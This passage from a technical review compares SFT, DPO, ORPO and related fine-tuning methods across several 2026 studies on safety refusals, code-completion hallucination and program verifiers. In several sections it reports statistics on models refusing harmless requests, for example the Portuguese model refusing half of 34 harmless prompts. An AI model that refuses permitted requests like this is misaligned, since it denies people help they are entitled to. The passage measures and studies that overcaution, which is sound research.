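On maths, KL-regularized training's average is 3 points higher than SFT's. It should be lower if all the methods were equal at small budgets and KL-regularized training held up better at large ones. On the other three subjects, the confidence intervals of all six methods overlap. Only ORPO's lead on maths fits the paper's account well.

That lead also came with lower maths accuracy. After training on 800,000 tokens of maths, the ORPO model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time and solved 60.0% of the test problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting gave harmful answers 9.3% of the time and solved 73.5%. ORPO may have preserved more of the original behaviour partly because it taught the model less. Vennemeyer and colleagues also put unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so DPO and ORPO both had safety information that SFT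 lacked. ORPO seems to have benefited more from it than DPO did, perhaps because its SFT term limits how far the probabilities of the chosen answers can drift.

A second test measured how strongly the models endorsed statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. Agreement rose clearly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably under ORPO or KL-regularized training. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable. Inoculation prompting therefore did well on one test but no better than SFT on the other, so safety needs more than one measurement. The researchers also did not count refusals of harmless requests, and some of the safer models may simply have refused more.

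### Model size on its own

In that experiment, the choice of loss mattered more when there was more training data. At 25,000 tokens, results depended mainly on which model the researchers had trained. By 400,000 tokens, models trained with the same loss had begun to produce similar results. The effect of model size is less clear because the five models come from three families and differ in many ways besides size.

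Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, isolated the effect of model size better by training related models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their models were verifiers, which judge programs without running them. Each received two to five programs for the same problem and had to pick the only one that passes every test. Random guessing would succeed 32% of the time. The training set had 50,000 examples, and every method got the same number of gradient updates.

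The full method was GRPO with written reasoning. The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time:

- On-policy training mattered most for the smallest model and less as size grew. At 14 billion parameters, DPO on fixed data came close to the full method at less than a fifth of the cost, though GRPO still did best on programs from stronger models and on misleadingly edited ones.
- Wrong answers improved the choice of the best program by a similar amount at every size. They helped more with ranking all the programs as models grew, and they kept the training of larger models stable.
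- Written reasoning did little for the smallest model but was essential for the largest.

The second result is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training against wrong answers didn't reduce forgetting, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how well a model learns a new judgment. Training against wrong answers could easily improve that learning without reducing forgetting. Similarly, a large verifier that learns well from fixed data may still forget more of its other abilities than it would with on-policy data.

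### A code model that DPO made much worse

DPO's worst failure was in code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program as the programmer types. Small models often fill it with a function or variable that doesn't exist. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, tried to prevent this with about 100,000 pairs of completions. In each pair, the chosen completion was the code a developer had written, and the rejected one, written by an OpenAI model, contained a plausible but invented method, argument, variable or import.

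They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with SFT on the chosen side of each pair, and with DPO and ORPO on the full pairs. The table shows how often the models reproduced the developer's code exactly, first on a test of invented names and then on gaps several lines long.

| Training | 3B: invented names | 3B: long gaps | 7B: invented names | 7B: long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 27.1% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
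| SFT | 58.7% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 22.9% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 9.3% | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 19.5% | 24.2% | 3.4% |

SFT and ORPO scored almost the same, and DPO left both models far worse than no additional training did on the main test. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the DPO models writing past the end of the gap. But cutting each completion to the right number of lines raised the DPO scores only to 16.9% and 25.8%, so most completions were wrong even within the gap.

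Likelihood displacement is a better candidate explanation for the collapse, because the two completions in most pairs differ by only one name. ORPO learned from the same pairs without collapsing, as one would expect if its SFT term kept the probabilities of the chosen completions from falling. Tracking those probabilities during training would test this explanation.

Poor settings could also be responsible. The study completed only four DPO and ORPO runs, one for each combination of method and model, and gives no value for $\beta$. SFT was also sensitive to the amount of data. Training on 5,000 correct demonstrations lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.9% to 18.7%, and training on 20,000 lowered it to 26.9%. With 50,000 the score rose to 61.7%, and doubling the data to 100,000 brought no further gain.

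SFT did so well because it imitated ordinary code written by developers. The paper argues that its hard rejected examples explain the result, but they can't have had much influence, because SFT didn't train on them and the main run didn't select examples by difficulty.

Nearly every training completion was about one line long, and the 3-billion-parameter model learned from SFT and ORPO to write short completions even for long gaps, a familiar side effect that shows in its long-gap column. DPO caused less of this. The larger model didn't have this problem, possibly because it had enough capacity to distinguish short gaps from long ones, but the test had only 118 long gaps, too few to tell whether that is the reason.

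### Perfect training scores and no refusals

DPO can also fail by changing almost nothing. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used DPO to try to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. They tried three times across two generations of the model, once each with preference pairs from an existing dataset, pairs that ranked a refusal above the model's own harmful answer, and about 28,400 pairs made by others. None of these attempts made the model safer.

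In the longer run of the second attempt, DPO's training accuracy reached nearly 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Like DPO's loss, this accuracy reflects only whether the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began, not which of the two is more probable.

The training log reports a reward of 0.85 for chosen answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means their log-probability rose by 8.5, which makes a typical refusal about 5,000 times more probable than before. The reported margin of 1.03 means that the probability of refusals relative to harmful answers rose by a factor of about 30,000. If a refusal started out a million times less probable than the harmful answer, it would still be about 34 times less probable afterwards, and the user would see no change. DPO made the chosen answers more probable but not by enough, so this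 failure isn't likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers lose probability.

Menezes and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful replies to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. Before SFT, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

The researchers needed several attempts to find a good mixture. In an earlier version, only about a tenth of the examples were general, and in a small test the model refused all 16 harmful requests but also half of the 34 harmless ones. The researchers later varied only the share of general examples. Raising it from 10% to 50% reduced refusals of harmless requests from 32.4% to 5.9%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 100% to 87.5%. These percentages are imprecise because each test used so few prompts, but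 the drop in needless refusals is large and supports the earlier evidence that demonstrations can teach a model when to refuse if they include examples of both refusing and answering.

The comparison with DPO is much less controlled. The on-policy attempt ran for only 153 training steps at a learning rate of 1e-6, and it began from an earlier generation of the model. The third attempt began from the same checkpoint as the successful SFT, but the paper gives no scores for it.

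### When the two losses are nearly the same

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) worked at a much smaller scale, training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. When trained on 283,000 labeled examples, the model reached a best accuracy of 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO.

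They expected DPO to need an SFT stage first, but there is a simple reason why it didn't. With only two possible labels, let $z$ be the log-odds of the right one. The losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

where the second follows the paper's formula for DPO, which leaves out the reference model. (Including it would subtract a fixed number from $z$ for each example.) Both losses fall as $z$ rises, and they differ only in how quickly the push fades. The rejected label adds no information either, because naming the right label already rules out the other one.

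The small advantage of using both methods is weak evidence that combining them helps. It amounts to about 73 of the 40,430 test questions. Feng and Yang ran each setting once, tried several settings for DPO, and used the same test questions to pick the best checkpoint. Increasing the training data a hundredfold raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%, so the amount of data mattered far more than the choice of loss.

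They also used DPO to train the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the real lines as chosen answers and the model's own attempts as rejected ones. DPO improved overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points out of 100, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. The largest set, with 325 pairs, gave no improvement. It contained only 65 different prompts, so most of the extra pairs repeated a prompt with a different rejected answer.

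### Safety pairs with a clear contrast

DPO did well when the two answers in each pair clearly differed. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained chat models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,406 harmful prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. They compared DPO with three methods that steer a model's internal activations, and DPO produced the safest models by a wide margin.

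They did not train a version with SFT on the safe answers, but they applied SFT afterwards on 20,000 ordinary instructions to see whether the safety would last. The table shows results averaged over the three models. The first two columns show how often two kinds of reworded harmful request got a harmful answer.

| Training | Harmful answers, first kind | Harmful answers, second kind | Harmless requests refused |
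|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| DPO on safety pairs | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary SFT only | 73.5% | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| DPO, then ordinary SFT | 43.6% | 14.9% | 17.5% |

DPO raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests from 20.5% to 27.7%, far less than a uniform shift towards caution would predict. It lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 3.2. If the log-odds of refusing a harmless request had risen by the same amount, the refusal rate would have reached about 86%. This estimate mixes different prompts and averages over three models, but the gap is too large for that to explain. DPO seems to have improved the models' judgment as well as moving their threshold for refusal.

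Ordinary SFT then undid much of the safety gain from DPO. It also weakened refusals in models trained without DPO, which ended up less safe than the DPO models. The SFT instructions were ordinary requests for help, so almost nothing in the data reinforced refusals. Developers who fine-tune a released model on their own task should therefore test its refusals again, even if its makers trained them carefully.

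Guan and colleagues also varied the number of pairs for the smallest model, from 100 to about 63,000. The model trained with DPO generally got safer with more pairs, though it also trained for longer on larger sets. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer worked better than unfiltered ones, which agrees with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where pairs with two refusals did harm. With a few hundred filtered pairs, one of the steering methods could match or beat DPO.

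These results also help explain why the Portuguese model failed. Guan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher, and their models already refused many harmful requests, so the safe answers needed a smaller increase in probability to become more likely than the unsafe ones.

The other favorable result comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026). They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had been through SFT on general instructions and trained it on a mixture of general and safety data, using several preference methods. These included DPO, PPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The table shows how often each model answered harmful questions unsafely, first on questions like those in training and then on two unfamiliar sets.

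| Training | Familiar questions | First unfamiliar set | Second unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The model in the first row never saw the safety data, so it is not a fair baseline for SFT. ORPO is the closest substitute because it trains the model to imitate the same safe answers that DPO trains it to prefer. ORPO did well on familiar questions but much worse on new ones. The methods without an SFT term on the chosen answers generalized better, which suggests that imitating safe answers taught the model less about what makes a request harmful. However, ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's, which may also have contributed to the difference.

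None of the models in the table refused more than 2.2% of harmless requests, but these were ordinary instructions rather than harmless requests that look dangerous, so the test would miss most overcorrection. Training with DPO also produced some of the longest answers, which Janiak and colleagues link to the tendency to offer alternatives when refusing. Such answers are useful when a request is harmful but tiresome when someone asks a simple question.

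### The studies side by side

| Study | Models | Training data | Held equal | Judgment measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Five, 2B to 9B | 25,000 to 800,000 tokens | Task data, learning rate, LoRA settings | Resisting harmful requests; endorsing dark traits | Little difference at small budgets; ORPO safest on maths at large ones |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 50,000 examples | Gradient updates | Picking the correct program | On-policy data matters less with size; wrong answers help at every size |
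| Erfanian and colleagues | 3B, 7B | 100,000 pairs | Starting models and pairs | Avoiding invented names in code | SFT equals ORPO; DPO collapses |
| Menezes and colleagues | 1.7B | Up to 28,400 pairs for DPO; 3,519 examples for SFT | Starting model, in one attempt | Refusing harmful and harmless requests | DPO fails three times; mixed SFT works |
| Feng and Yang | 124M | 283,000 examples | Starting model and labels | Whether two questions match | All within 0.6 points |
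| Guan and colleagues | 1.5B, 8B, 14B | 5,406 pairs | Pairs, but no SFT on them | Refusing harmful and harmless requests | DPO beats steering; later SFT undoes much of it |
| Janiak and colleagues | 7B | About 20,000 examples | Starting model; data for all but SFT | Refusing harmful and harmless requests | DPO and PPO safest; ORPO weaker on new questions |

DPO's results in these studies tracked fairly closely how much the two answers differed. It worked when one answer was clearly safe and the other unsafe, made no difference when the answers were opposite labels that SFT could learn from equally well, and collapsed when the answers differed by one name. The Portuguese model is the exception even though a refusal and a harmful answer differ clearly, probably because its training was too light.

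ORPO's results vary more. It was the safest method on maths in one study, tied with SFT in another and was the weakest preference method on safety in a third. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Vennemeyer and colleagues started with chat models that already refused and tested whether those refusals survived unrelated training, so a loss that limited changes to the model had an advantage. Janiak and colleagues needed to teach refusals that their starting model mostly lacked, so limiting changes was less useful.

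The amount of data changed the outcome wherever researchers varied it, but not always in the same direction. Larger amounts of harmless task data reduced safety, more safety pairs improved it, and SFT on code went from harmful to helpful between 20,000 and 50,000 examples. A result at one data size therefore doesn't reliably predict the result at another.

No study in the table trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to detect unsafe answers but didn't train it with DPO because of the cost. Some experiments in earlier sections used larger models, such as the one by Cai and colleagues with up to 72 billion parameters, but that one measured programming. The delta learning and advice results come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the matched comparison of confidence comes from a 4-billion-parameter model.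 Whether SFT or DPO does more harm to a much larger model's judgment is an open question. The verifier study gives a reason not to extrapolate, because the value of both on-policy data and written reasoning changed between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.
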